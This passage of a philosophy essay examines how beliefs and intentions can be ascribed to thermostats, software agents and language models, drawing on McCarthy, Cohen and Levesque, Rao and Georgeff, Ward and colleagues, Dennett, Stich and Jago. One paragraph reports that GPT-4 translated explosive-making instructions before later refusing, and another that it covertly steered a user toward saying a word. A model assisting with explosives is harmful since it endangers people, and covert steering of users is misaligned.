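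Several assignments might meet these criteria, so McCarthy held that the machine believes $p$ only if it does so under every reasonably good assignment. He expected very different assignments to be rare, and compared the problem to a cryptogram, which almost never has two different solutions unless the message is very short.

McCarthy described a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise does nothing. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", along with the goal that the room should be OK. Dennett's thermostat could believe that the boiler was on, but McCarthy's has beliefs only about the room's temperature. McCarthy added that we could instead give it one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. That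 would be better for thinking about a faulty thermometer, so the choice depends partly on what we want to explain.

McCarthy admitted that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. Ascribing them was more useful when his house became too hot upstairs. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat had a false belief, and the actual cause was a stuck valve that kept a controller from shutting off the hot water.

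He said less about intention, but he suggested an axiom that a machine intends an action if it believes that it will perform the action and could do otherwise. He didn't offer this as a full definition, and he mentioned the philosopher David Armstrong's view that an intention also requires a commitment to getting the thing done one way or another. The axiom wrongly counts some foreseen side effects as intended. For example, it implies that a woman who goes to the dentist for a filling intends to hurt herself, because she believes that she will cause herself pain and she could stay at home.

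### Intention as a persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque made commitment central in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) and defined intention in terms of beliefs, goals and time. They used possible worlds, as Hintikka did, but each of their worlds is a complete course of events. An agent chooses the courses of events she prefers from those she believes possible, and her goals are whatever is true in all the ones she chooses.

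A *persistent goal* has three clauses. The woman has a persistent goal that $p$, for example that her tooth has a filling, if:

- $p$ becomes true later in every course of events she has chosen;
- she believes that $p$ isn't true now;
- she will keep the goal at least until she believes that $p$ is true or that it never will be.

In symbols:

$$\text{PGOAL}(p) = \text{GOAL}(\text{later } p) \wedge \text{BEL}(\neg p) \wedge \big[\text{GOAL}(\text{later } p)\ \text{until}\ (\text{BEL}(p) \vee \text{BEL}(\text{never } p))\big]$$

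To intend an action is to have a persistent goal of believing that one is about to do it and then immediately doing it. If a woman who intends to ring her dentist sits on her phone and it dials his number, she has rung him but hasn't done what she intended, because she didn't believe she was about to ring him.

Cohen and Levesque wanted their definition to account for the roles Bratman gave to intentions, such as making people try again after a failure. If the dentist is ill on Tuesday, the woman still believes her tooth needs filling and that somebody can fill it, so she keeps the goal and has a reason to make another appointment.

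Requiring an agent to keep a goal until she believes it is achieved or impossible is too strict for many ordinary intentions. Suppose a woman intends to have a tooth filled only because her employer is paying. If the employer withdraws the offer, she should be free to cancel, even though the tooth is unfilled and could still be filled. Cohen and Levesque therefore let an agent hold a goal relative to a condition, and drop the goal if she comes to believe that the condition no longer holds. They called an agent without such conditions fanatical.

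### Expecting pain without intending it

Suppose the woman believes only three courses of events are possible: she has the filling on Tuesday and it hurts, she has it on Friday and it hurts, or she never has it and avoids the pain. She chooses the two with a filling. She is in pain in both, so pain is one of her goals by Cohen and Levesque's definition.

They accepted this but denied that the pain had to be a *persistent* goal. If she reads about a new anaesthetic on Wednesday, she may come to believe that a painless filling is possible. She can then drop the goal of being in pain, although she doesn't believe that she has been in pain or that she never will be. Pain is therefore not a persistent goal, so she doesn't intend it.

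This works only if she changes her mind. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, objected that the problem remains for someone who always believes the side effect will occur. If the woman is certain about the pain right up to the filling, she has no reason to drop it as a goal. Whether she intends the pain on Monday then depends on what she happens to read on Wednesday, which is odd because her state of mind on Monday could be the same either way.

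### Separate worlds for belief, desire and intention

Rao and Georgeff developed one of the best-known BDI models, in which an agent has separate beliefs, desires and intentions. They treated intention as a basic state, which is closer to Bratman's view than defining it in terms of beliefs and goals.

Each world in Rao and Georgeff's model is a tree with one past and many possible futures. If the woman doesn't know whether the dentist is open today, she has different trees for the two possibilities. If she knows he is open and can choose whether to go, one tree has a branch for each choice. She has separate sets of trees for her beliefs, goals and intentions. (Rao and Georgeff use "goals" for desires that are consistent with each other and that the agent believes she can achieve.) She believes whatever is true in all her belief trees, and the same rule applies to goals and intentions.

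Every belief tree must contain a goal tree, which we can get by pruning the branches the agent doesn't want. Every goal tree must in turn contain an intention tree with only what the agent has committed to. But the agent can also have goal and intention trees that aren't part of any belief tree.

Suppose a dental patient has a single belief tree, and every branch with a filling also has pain. Her intention trees can include a pruned copy of that tree and another in which she has the filling painlessly. She has the filling in both but pain in only one, so she intends the filling and not the pain, even if she never doubts that the filling will hurt. She can still use that belief in her planning, for example by taking a painkiller with her.

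However, the solution is too permissive, because it also lets the patient intend to have the filling without intending to go to the dentist. She believes that she can't have one without the other, but the model allows her an intention tree in which someone fills her tooth at home. If she knows it is time to leave, intending the filling but not the journey violates Bratman's norm of means-end coherence. The model treats the journey, which is a means, the same way as the pain, which is a side effect, because she is equally certain that both accompany the filling.

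Like Hintikka's rule, this one has implausible consequences. Every logical truth holds in all the agent's intention trees, so she intends that one plus one equal two. Rao and Georgeff acknowledged this problem but kept the standard rule for simplicity.

### Three ways to stay committed

Rao and Georgeff could now describe agents that differ in how long they keep their intentions. The table shows when each strategy would let the woman give up her intention to have the filling.

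| What changes | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| She believes that she has had the filling | yes | yes | yes |
| She no longer believes that she can have it | no | yes | yes |
| She no longer has it as a goal | no | no | yes |

An agent can also combine strategies. She might be open-minded about her ends but single-minded about the means, so that she is free to stop wanting a sound tooth, but as long as she wants one, she won't reconsider which dentist to use.

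In Rao and Georgeff's logic, nobody can intend something without believing it possible, so a woman blindly committed to having a filling can't believe it is impossible before she believes she has had it. Rao and Georgeff also assume that nobody keeps an intention forever. It follows that she will eventually believe she has had the filling, even if no dentist has treated her. If all her beliefs are also true, she really will have it. Rao and Georgeff conceded that this theorem was less useful than one would like, because the proof doesn't depend on her acting on her intention. They proved a better result for a single-minded agent, who will come to believe that she has succeeded if she does only what she intends and doesn't forget what she expected her actions to achieve.

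The logic keeps much of Bratman's theory. Intentions are distinct from desires, they persist, and they have to fit the agent's beliefs. The player of the linked video games can't intend to hit both targets, because none of her belief trees has a branch on which she hits both. An agent needs to believe only that she *can* do what she intends, so Bratman can intend to stop at the bookshop without believing he will remember to.

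Rao and Georgeff said they had covered only how agents keep intentions, not how they form them by deliberation or reconsider them. For example, a woman on her way to the theatre sees a poster for a string quartet, but she still wants to go to the theatre and still can. If she is an open-minded agent, she could change her goal at that point, but the logic has no rule for when the change would be worth the effort. It also lets a designer break a large action into smaller ones, but doesn't specify when an agent should work out the details of a partial plan.

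Rao and Georgeff (1995) presented the same division as a design for software that manages air traffic, telecommunications networks or spacecraft. Beliefs represent the program's information, desires represent what it is trying to achieve, and intentions represent what it has decided to do. If such a program intends to land a certain plane first, its memory may contain an entry that a programmer designed to record that intention. A neural network trained on examples has no entries labelled this way, so an engineer needs a different kind of definition to determine what it intends.

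### Would the agent still do it if the outcome were guaranteed?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, defined the intention *with which* an agent acts. In their basic version, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be at least as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under it. For example, someone who waters their plants to make them grow wouldn't bother if the plants were certain to grow anyway.

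To make this precise, Ward and colleagues use a causal model, which specifies what affects what, how likely each circumstance is, and what the agent values. The agent follows a policy $\pi$, a rule for what to do given what it observes, and we compare this with an alternative policy $\hat\pi$. The main condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{U} U\Big] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{U} U_{Y_{\pi}|W}\Big]$$

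The left side is the total utility the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if, in the circumstances $W$, the things in $Y$ turned out as they would have under the actual policy. $Y$ and $W$ must also be as small as possible, so that we don't count outcomes that make no difference.

In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose he values the payout at 10, the loss of the garage at $-4$, and the loss of the car at $-1$ because he would be sorry about it. Starting the fire gives him $10 - 4 - 1 = 5$, and doing nothing gives him 0. We can now guarantee one outcome at a time and calculate what he would get by doing nothing.

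| Guaranteed outcome | Bob's utility if he does nothing | Is it at least 5? |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays him | 10 | yes |
| The garage burns down | 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 | yes |
| The fire destroys Alice's car | −1 | no |

By this test, Bob intends to get the money and to burn down the garage, but not to destroy the car. Burning the garage is a means because, if it were certain to burn down anyway, he would get the payout without acting. The woman's journey to the dentist passes the test for the same reason, but her pain fails it. The test also distinguishes Bratman's two bombers, since only Terror Bomber could stay at home if the children were certain to die anyway.

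$Y$ can contain more than one outcome because people often act for several reasons at once. In another of their examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax bill. Suppose each benefit is worth 3 to her and the donation costs 5, so donating gives her $9 - 5 = 4$. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she donated, keeping her money would be worth only 3, so she would still donate. If two were guaranteed, keeping it would be worth 6, so she wouldn't. Each benefit belongs to a smallest set that passes the test, so she intends all three. The charity also sends her a newsletter, but she doesn't intend to get it because she doesn't care about it.

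Whether a program intends an outcome also depends on the circumstances. A video app's recommendation program gets utility whenever its user watches, and sometimes he falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching. The program doesn't intend him to watch while asleep, because he would have fallen asleep whatever it recommended. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner could instead imply that the program intended him to watch *only* when he was asleep, if that was its best possible outcome.

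All this depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. McCarthy had argued that questions about what would have happened often have definite answers only within a theory. Two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell can settle the matter by watching a film, because they share a theory of skiing. A causal model is a theory of this kind, and what an agent intends depends on the agent's own model. Ward and colleagues use a familiar philosophical example in which a man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted to kill his uncle, but he didn't intend to do it by running over the pedestrian.

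The definition doesn't cover everything Bratman meant by intention. When Ada settled on the bus, the tram was already just as good, without guaranteeing any outcome, so under the definition there is nothing she intended to achieve by choosing one over the other. Compared with staying at home, she does intend to get into town. That is a reasonable account of her reasons, but it leaves out the commitment that leads her to look up the bus timetable. Ward and colleagues say their definition captures commitment because a policy can include future actions. But their model has only one decision, the choice of a policy, so the agent has no later point at which to reconsider.

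### Tests on a game-playing agent and GPT-4

Researchers can rarely examine the causal model inside a machine learning system, so Ward and colleagues also proposed a behavioural version of the definition, in which researchers guarantee an outcome and check whether the system changes its behaviour. They proved that the two versions agree for an agent that would choose the best policy after any change to its surroundings and that departs from the alternative policy only for a strict gain.

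Ward and colleagues first applied the behavioural test to experiments by Lauro Langosco and colleagues on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent had learned to play with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put a coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end, so by the test it didn't intend to get the coin. Another agent had trained on levels with coins in many different places. It no longer headed for the end when a coin was directly in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. Ward and colleagues noted that a full test would have to check every smallest set of outcomes, which isn't feasible. Strictly, the experiment showed only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason by itself for what the first agent did.

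Ward and colleagues then tried some examples on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 told him to chew the aspirin. The researchers took this change as evidence that it had intended to get him to seek medical help. In another example, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit, stopping when the user mentioned a banana but continuing when he mentioned an apple.

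Ward and colleagues also described a case in which the test gave the wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, into English. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make the explosive. They suggested that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, much as the nephew didn't recognise the pedestrian. Alternatively, it may have recognised their purpose all along, and the user's remark made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

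Both explanations point to the same weakness in the method. The extra sentence was meant only to guarantee an outcome, but it also gave the model new information. The same doubt applies to the ambulance example, because "call for help" is poor advice for someone who has already done so, and a system that had merely learned what doctors say in each situation would also change its answer. The banana example is better because the comparison with the apple shows that not just any mention of fruit would make the hints stop. These 2024 demonstrations used individual conversations, and later models may respond differently. A stronger test would use many wordings and include sentences that convey the same information without guaranteeing the outcome.

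### A test that a thermostat passes

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that, by their behavioural test, a very wide range of systems have intentions. McCarthy's thermostat appears to be one of them. It turns the heating on in a cold room but would leave the heating off if we guaranteed that the room would be warm, so by the test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues say that ascribing intentions is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent, but they don't say how good the model has to be.

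A definition of this kind still makes disagreements easier to resolve. Someone who doubts that GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" can repeat the test, challenge the causal model, or show that the added sentence changed something else. But passing the test wouldn't show that the thermostat intends to warm the room in the sense that Ada intends to take the bus. Rao and Georgeff rejected Cohen and Levesque's definition because it gave the wrong result in the dentist example, and Ward and colleagues defended theirs with examples like Bob's garage. Both arguments rely on what we would ordinarily say about people. We agree much less about what to say of thermostats and language models, so examples about people give the definitions less support when they are applied to machines.

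## What the intentional stance and the formal view of belief need from each other

Dennett's observer and the decision theorist both predict what an agent will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it and working out which action they favour, but each approach supplies something the other lacks. Decision theory is mainly a way to get from beliefs and desires to an action. Without a record of the agent's choices, it doesn't give us the beliefs and desires to start from. Dennett's rules do, but they also require us to expect the agent to act rationally, and they don't explain what acting rationally is.

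### Three kinds of psychology

Dennett compared the two approaches in *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* (1981). Folk psychology is the everyday practice of saying things like "She took the umbrella because she thought it would rain." Intentional system theory is a tidied-up replacement for it, about what a perfectly rational agent would believe, want and do. Sub-personal cognitive psychology studies the mechanisms that make us behave roughly like that agent.

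Dennett hoped to replace the everyday idea of belief with an exact one, as the logician Alonzo Church did for the idea of an "effective procedure", a method anyone can follow mechanically to get an answer. Church's definition is equivalent to what an idealised computer can calculate. Mathematicians generally accept it, though nobody can prove that it matches the old idea, because the old idea wasn't exact. Dennett knew that the match would be worse for belief. According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, he wanted to keep only "the parts of folk psychology worth caring about".

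Dennett expected the finished theory to be closely related to epistemic logic (the logic of knowledge and belief), decision theory and game theory, and to overlap with them. All of these, he wrote, are "similarly abstract, normative and couched in intentional language". They describe what an agent should conclude or do, whatever it is made of. For example, he was willing to bet in 1971 that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He expected the same of any Martians we could talk to. The prediction depends only on what the right answer is and on their being able and willing to give it, so its success doesn't show how they multiply.

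Dennett thought intentional system theory was empty *as psychology* because it takes intelligence for granted. A theorist who says that one part of the brain sends another a message has assumed that the second part can understand messages. Dennett called this taking out a loan of intelligence, which the theorist has to repay in sub-personal psychology by describing mechanisms simple enough to work without understanding anything.

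### Beliefs and centres of gravity

Dennett used two terms from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach to say what kind of thing a belief is. Peijnenburg (1999), in *Are There Mental Entities?*, explains them with examples taken or adapted from Reichenbach. For example, "The species of wallabies has its home in Australia" means only that all wallabies descend from ancestors that lived there. The species is an *abstractum*, because we can translate everything we say about it into statements about wallabies.

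*Illata* are things we infer, such as atoms and radio waves. Reichenbach imagined birds that cast one shadow on the ground and another on an upright screen. Someone who saw only the shadows could describe them as carefully as they liked without describing the birds. They could infer that there were birds, but only with some probability, because either could exist without the other.

A centre of gravity is an abstractum. An engineer can calculate a loaded van's centre of gravity and use it to predict whether the van will tip over on a slope, but a mechanic who takes the van apart won't find it among the pieces. Dennett thought the beliefs and desires of intentional system theory were abstracta too, and called them "calculation bound entities or logical constructs". If there are inner states that cause behaviour, they are illata, and sub-personal psychology should study them.

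In one of Dennett's examples, Jacques shoots Pierre in Trafalgar Square and Sherlock arrests Jacques on the spot. Tom reads about it in *The Times* and Boris in *Pravda*. All four men now believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, but Dennett argues that they are unlikely to share a single inner state, because they learned about it in such different ways and it matters to them so differently. Stich agrees, but replies that to count as the same belief, their inner states need only be similar enough for the purposes of the conversation. Two people can both be tall without being the same height. So the four men's beliefs could still be inner states, though not identical ones.

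Dennett describes two robots, Ruth and Sally, that both behave like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely copy Mary's, while Sally produces the same actions by a different method, perhaps with different delays and slips. If we attribute all of Mary's beliefs and desires to both robots, we can predict Sally's actions just as accurately as Ruth's. A decision theorist who knew only their choices would also give all three the same credences and utilities. Neither Dennett nor the formal-construct view requires a separate inner item for each belief, though such items may exist.

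Dennett also had a moral reason for wanting this result. Suppose believing snow is white meant having a particular kind of brain state, or running a particular program, and scientists then discovered that people have no such state or program in common. We would have to conclude that people don't believe snow is white. If the same happened with every belief, it would be hard to keep treating anyone as responsible for what they do.

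### A decision table for a mouse

In 1971 Dennett described a mouse with two mouseholes in view, one guarded by a cat and the other with cheese beside it. Anyone can tell which hole the mouse will run to, even without seeing an experiment with mice. Dennett gave no numbers, but we can add some to see what each approach contributes. The cat is on the left and the cheese is on the right.

| | Number | Where it comes from |
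|---|---|---|
| Credence that the cat is on the left | 0.99 | Stance: the mouse can see it |
| Credence that the cat is on the right | 0.001 | Stance: the mouse sees no cat there |
| Credence that the cheese is on the right | 0.95 | Stance: the mouse can see it |
| Value of the cheese | 10 | Stance: the mouse needs food |
| Value of meeting the cat | −1,000 | Stance: the mouse needs to survive |
| Value of staying put | 0 | Our choice of a zero point |
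| **Score for going right** | 0.95 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = **8.5** | Formula |
| **Score for going left** | −0.99 × 1,000 = **−990** | Formula |
| **Score for staying put** | **0** | Formula |

The score for going left ignores the slim chance of finding cheese there, which would hardly change the score. Dennett's rules justify saying that the mouse is nearly certain about the cat and wants to avoid the cat much more than it wants the cheese, but they don't justify these exact numbers.

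The formula gives an answer even when the numbers are absurd. If we enter +1,000 for meeting the cat, going left scores 990 and the mouse should run to the cat. We could also give Dennett's lectern a value of 10 for staying put and 0 for everything else, and correctly predict that it won't move. We can't tell from the arithmetic that we have made a mistake about the mouse or wasted our time on the lectern. Dennett's rules exclude the first set of numbers, and his requirement that the stance should let us predict something we couldn't already predict excludes the second.

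A decision theorist could reply that representation theorems provide another source of numbers, since they let us work out credences and utilities from an agent's choices. But that takes a long record of consistent choices, which someone who has just met the mouse doesn't have.

Even with such a record, we would have to decide what counts as the same choice. Dennett makes this point against the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who wanted laws connecting physical stimuli with bodily movements. Suppose a mouse learns to get food by taking four steps forward and pressing a bar with its nose, and we then move the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had learned only a series of movements, it would take four steps and jab its nose into the air. We expect it to take a fifth step, because we think it wants the food and can see where the bar is. "Going right" in the table likewise covers any movements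 that would get the mouse to the cheese.

People also respond to how things seem to them. Suppose a man has learned to press the button under the longer of two lines. If we show him an optical illusion in which two equal lines look unequal, he will press the button under the one that looks longer. A table that listed only the real lengths would not predict this.

The stance also needs the formula. "The mouse will do what is rational" is enough to predict its behavior when the cat is on one side and the cheese is on the other, but not when the mouse has to take a risk to eat. If its credence that there is a cat on the right rises from 0.001 to 0.01, going right scores $9.5 - 10 = -0.5$, and it should stay where it is. If it is also starving, so that the cheese is worth 100, going right scores $95 - 10 = 85$, and it should go. Without the formula, we could still say that hunger justifies taking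 more risks, but not how much more.

Decision theory can't give Dennett a complete account of rationality, however. Under his rules, we attribute to a creature the beliefs it ought to have, but Stich doubts that we know what this means. When a fly passes a frog, should the frog believe that there is an insect to its right, that there is food there, or only that flicking out its tongue will get it something tasty? Stich thinks our answers draw on different ideas, some from evolution and some from logic, which often conflict. For example, an animal that falls ill after eating one berry may be more likely to survive if it believes that every similar berry is poisonous, even if most aren't.

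The formal view offers a partial answer to the berry example. Suppose the animal has a credence of 0.02 that the next berry is poisonous, and assigns a value of 10 to eating a good berry and −1,000 to eating a poisonous one. The expected value of eating the berry is $0.98 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 1{,}000 = -10.2$, so the animal should leave it alone. We can therefore treat its caution as rational without attributing a false belief to it. However, this doesn't help us choose between the three descriptions of what the frog believes, because we could use any of them as a label in the table and get the same expected value.

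### Believing everything that follows

Both views start with an agent that believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, a property logicians call *logical omniscience*. In Hintikka's model, this property follows from the definition of belief, on which an agent believes whatever is true in every possible world compatible with its beliefs. Suppose that $p$ entails $q$ and a woman believes $p$. Then $p$ is true in every world compatible with her beliefs. Since $q$ is true wherever $p$ is, $q$ is also true in all of those worlds, so she believes $q$. This holds whether the proof that $p$ entails $q$ takes one line or a thousand pages.

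Credences have the same problem. The rules of probability require her credence in $q$ to be at least as high as her credence in $p$, and her credence in any logical or mathematical falsehood to be 0. Suppose we offer her a ticket that pays a dollar if 2,021 is prime. She can't tell at a glance and would pay 30 cents for it, which seems sensible. But $2{,}021 = 43 \times 47$, so it isn't prime in any possible world, and according to the model she should pay nothing.

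Dennett starts with such an agent because we can predict what the mouse or the traveller on her way to platform 4 will do only if we assume that they combine their beliefs. This doesn't mean that mice think about logic. We make the same prediction whether we attribute to the mouse the belief that it had better not go left if the cat is there, or just say that it follows a rule taking it from "The cat is on the left" to "I had better go right."

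Dennett accepted in 1971 that no actual creature believes all the truths of logic, and that some may follow invalid rules. If a creature drew a simple inference about food but not about predators, we could describe it as following a separate rule for each subject. But he thought each such gap makes predicting from beliefs and desires more cumbersome, until we have to switch to the design stance.

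### The wrong change

Stich objected in 1981 that if only ideally rational agents have beliefs, we can't describe ordinary mistakes. In his example, a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change. Stich supposes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. We explain people's mistakes like this all the time, but an ideally rational agent can't get a sum wrong. Psychologists also study the mistakes people regularly make in reasoning, and Stich argues that their theories would make no sense on the idealized view of belief.

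Stich makes a similar complaint about desires. In his example, Brown collects spiders, though they are worth nothing and he doesn't even find them pretty, and he spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for one. It is hard to see why he *ought* to want it, so on Stich's reading of Dennett we can't say that he does. Decision theory lets us say so, because its axioms require only that Brown's preferences be consistent, however highly he values the spider. The formal view therefore allows a wider range of desires than Dennett's, though it is just as strict about what follows from a belief.

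Stich thinks we measure other people against ourselves, not against an ideal. He supports this with two factory workers. Oscar is an engineer whose job is to stop dangerous operations. After an explosion, a board of inquiry learns that his data logically implied an equation that any competent safety engineer would recognise as a sign of trouble. But deriving the equation required a theorem that nobody proved until six months after the accident, so Oscar has an excellent excuse. Otto's job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. He can't excuse himself by saying that he had memorised this rule and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to give the order. We can imagine missing what Oscar missed but can hardly imagine missing what Otto claims to have missed, so we suspect Otto of hiding something.

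Dennett replied that beliefs and desires can't explain a genuine slip, so the stance isn't at fault for failing to explain it in those terms. Jago (2006), in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, accepts this for a slip like the boy's, but not for mistakes that come from limited time or memory. Suppose a chess player loses because he has little time and can think only a few moves ahead. He knows the rules and can see the board, so the winning moves follow from what he believes, and Dennett's observer would predict that he will play them. He misses them even though his thinking didn't malfunction. He can explain why he missed them, and with another hour he might have found them.

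Jago isn't satisfied with Stich's alternative either. A master who imagines herself in a beginner's place may be unable to understand his last move, but she can still say that he thought it was a good one.

### Counting steps of reasoning

Dennett advised assuming perfect rationality and revising downwards as necessary. Jago argues that nobody has explained how to revise. We might remove all the beliefs that an agent isn't aware of, as the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern suggested, but Jago thinks we could then use whatever determines awareness to define belief directly. Or we might remove the beliefs that take the longest reasoning to reach, but we can't tell from a list of an agent's beliefs how the agent reached them. For example, a woman who believes that it is raining, that the match is off if it is raining, and that the match is off may have worked out the last belief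 from the other two, or she may have heard that the match was off and inferred the connection with the rain.

Jago therefore builds upwards, starting with what the agent has observed. We choose the rules of inference that we expect the agent to use, and let each step add one sentence that follows by one of the rules. Since the agent could draw different conclusions first, the possible lines of reasoning spread out like the branches of a tree. Jago cuts off every branch after the same number of steps, $\delta$, which leaves a shape like a fan. The agent believes whatever it could reach within the fan:

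$$\text{Bel}\,\varphi \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \Diamond^{\delta}\varphi$$

Here $\Diamond\varphi$ means that some possible next step leads to a point where the agent has the sentence $\varphi$, and $\Diamond^{\delta}\varphi$ means that some sequence of $\delta$ steps does so. To choose $\delta$, we look for the smallest set of beliefs that would explain what the agent does, and count the steps it would take to reach them.

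This gives the right result for the factory workers. Otto needed one step to get from "The red light is flashing" to "I must order an evacuation," while Oscar needed a proof that nobody had found. If we set $\delta$ at five, we can conclude that Otto believes he must order the evacuation and that Oscar doesn't believe the equation, without having to imagine ourselves in their places.

In the model, an agent that could draw any of ten conclusions in one step believes all ten when $\delta$ is 1, even though drawing them all would take ten steps. This suits Jago's purpose because he wants to attribute only beliefs the agent could assent to, and people usually answer one question at a time.

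The results also depend on which rules we choose. Most people find it easy to reason from "If it rained, the grass is wet" and "It rained" to "The grass is wet." Many find it harder to reason from the same conditional and "The grass isn't wet" to "It didn't rain." In one standard set of rules, justifying the second pattern takes seven steps. Jago accepts that this fits people's difficulty but doesn't explain it, since we could have chosen rules that made the second pattern basic.

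Wherever we cut the fan, an agent may believe $p$ and "if $p$ then $q$" without believing $q$, because $q$ is one step past the cut. Jago compares this to drawing a line between red and orange on a chart where the colours change gradually. Any exact line is somewhat artificial, but the colours at the two ends are still different.

Another difficulty is that a mathematician may reason through hundreds of steps in her field but very few when choosing shoes for an icy day. Jago would count only steps relevant to the behaviour we are explaining, so the mathematician's proofs don't commit us to anything about her choice of shoes.

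The lemonade boy is harder to fit into the model because he reached a wrong answer rather than just failing to reach the right one, and valid rules would never produce a wrong answer. But we could give him an invalid rule, as Dennett allowed in 1971, and use it to predict his mistakes. If he adds each column separately and forgets to carry, he will add 37 cents and 28 cents and get 55 instead of 65, and a customer who pays with a dollar will get 45 cents back instead of 35.

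According to Stich, Dennett held that a rigorous prediction of this kind would really come from the design or physical stance. The prediction does use information about how the boy does sums, but to predict what he will hand over we also need his belief that the total is 55 cents and his desire to give the right change. It seems better to say that the intentional stance can allow for mistakes, as long as we learn from observation which mistakes the agent makes.

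### Is a real pattern more than a useful construct?

If beliefs are abstracta, it isn't obvious in what sense they are real. Dennett answers that they are real patterns, since attributing them lets us describe behaviour much more briefly than a full listing would. In *Real Patterns*, he quotes a summary of his view on which the pattern is "genuinely there" and is not just a useful approximation to something we could say more accurately in other terms. The mouse would avoid the cat by many different routes whether or not anyone was watching, and "It believes the cat is on the left" covers all of them.

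Reichenbach would have given a less definite answer. According to Peijnenburg, he thought that we decide whether an abstractum exists rather than discover it. We would probably say that a family's furniture exists but the height of a mountain doesn't, and we might not know what to say about human society. Once we have described all the wallabies, there is no further fact about whether the species exists. If beliefs are similar, Dennett and someone who calls them useful constructs may agree about everything the mouse does and would do, and disagree only about whether to use the word "exist".

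Reichenbach seems right that we can decide whether to say that centres of gravity exist, but that doesn't make beliefs fictions. We can't decide whether the van will tip over, and how well a short description fits the mouse's behaviour doesn't depend on us either. Few philosophers now deny that there are beliefs. Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski, in *Unreal Beliefs*, attribute this mainly to how hard it seems to do without the idea, in everyday life and in the sciences of the mind.

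A more substantial disagreement is over whether "She believes that it will rain" means more than that the pattern is present. Reichenbach's test is whether one could be true without the other. Dennett can count what the paralysed man who expects rain *would* do if he could move as part of the pattern, so the man still has both the belief and the pattern. Someone who thinks the man could lose all such dispositions and still have the belief is treating it as an illatum, something that behaviour only makes probable.

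The answer may also change as scientists learn more. Atoms were pure speculation for more than two thousand years after Democritus. Around 1800, chemists found that elements combine in fixed proportions by weight, and John Dalton realised that tiny particles would explain this. By the end of the century, most physicists agreed that atoms existed in their own right, though Ernst Mach still held that "atom" was only shorthand for relations between larger things. Psychologists might one day find inner states that match our beliefs as neatly as atoms matched those proportions.

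Dennett admitted that the ordinary idea of belief lies "somewhere midway" between abstracta and illata. He divided the subject, leaving the abstracta to intentional system theory and the illata to sub-personal psychology. Peijnenburg objects that the mixture is the most interesting thing about beliefs, and that Reichenbach tried to explain it instead of removing it. Reichenbach came to compare inferring a belief to inferring atoms from the objects they make up, where what we infer is part of what we started from. If he was right, the decision table would still predict which hole the mouse runs to, but it would leave out part of what we mean by saying that the mouse believes there is a cat on the left.

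## Whether behaviour settles which beliefs and intentions a system has

Nora and Vera each take an umbrella to work, and carrying it is a loss of 2 to each of them. Nora's credence in rain is 0.3, and getting wet would be a loss of 10, so her expected loss without the umbrella would be $0.3 \times 10 = 3$. Vera's credence in rain is only 0.05, but she is wearing a suede coat and getting wet would be a loss of 50, so her expected loss without the umbrella would be $0.05 \times 50 = 2.5$. Both are better off carrying it, and a neighbour who watches them leave can't tell which of them thinks rain is more likely.

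The neighbour learns only that each woman's credence multiplied by her loss is more than 2. If the umbrella were heavier, Nora and Vera would choose differently, but Nora and Clara would still choose alike. Clara's credence is 0.06 and her loss would be 50, so her product is 3, the same as Nora's. To find the credence and the loss separately, we need some choices that depend on only one of them.

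| Choice | Nora (0.3, 10) | Vera (0.05, 50) | Clara (0.06, 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella at a cost of 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Carry a heavier one at a cost of 2.7 | yes | no | yes |
| Accept a loss of 20 to avoid a certain soaking | no | yes | yes |
| Pay 1 for a ticket worth 10 if it rains | yes | no | no |

In the third row the soaking is certain (say a sprinkler covers the only path), so the weather doesn't matter. In the last row nobody gets wet, so only the credence matters. By varying the prices, the neighbour could estimate both numbers as closely as she liked, provided the women chose consistently and didn't change their minds.

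### What complete preferences leave open

Like Ramsey's bets, the ticket works as a test only if the prize is worth the same to Nora in any weather. Suppose we drop that assumption and let the utility of an outcome depend on the state of the world in which she gets it. Then, even if we knew all her preferences between acts, we could replace her credences with very different ones and make up for it in the utilities:

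$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) \;=\; \sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(f(s))\right]$$

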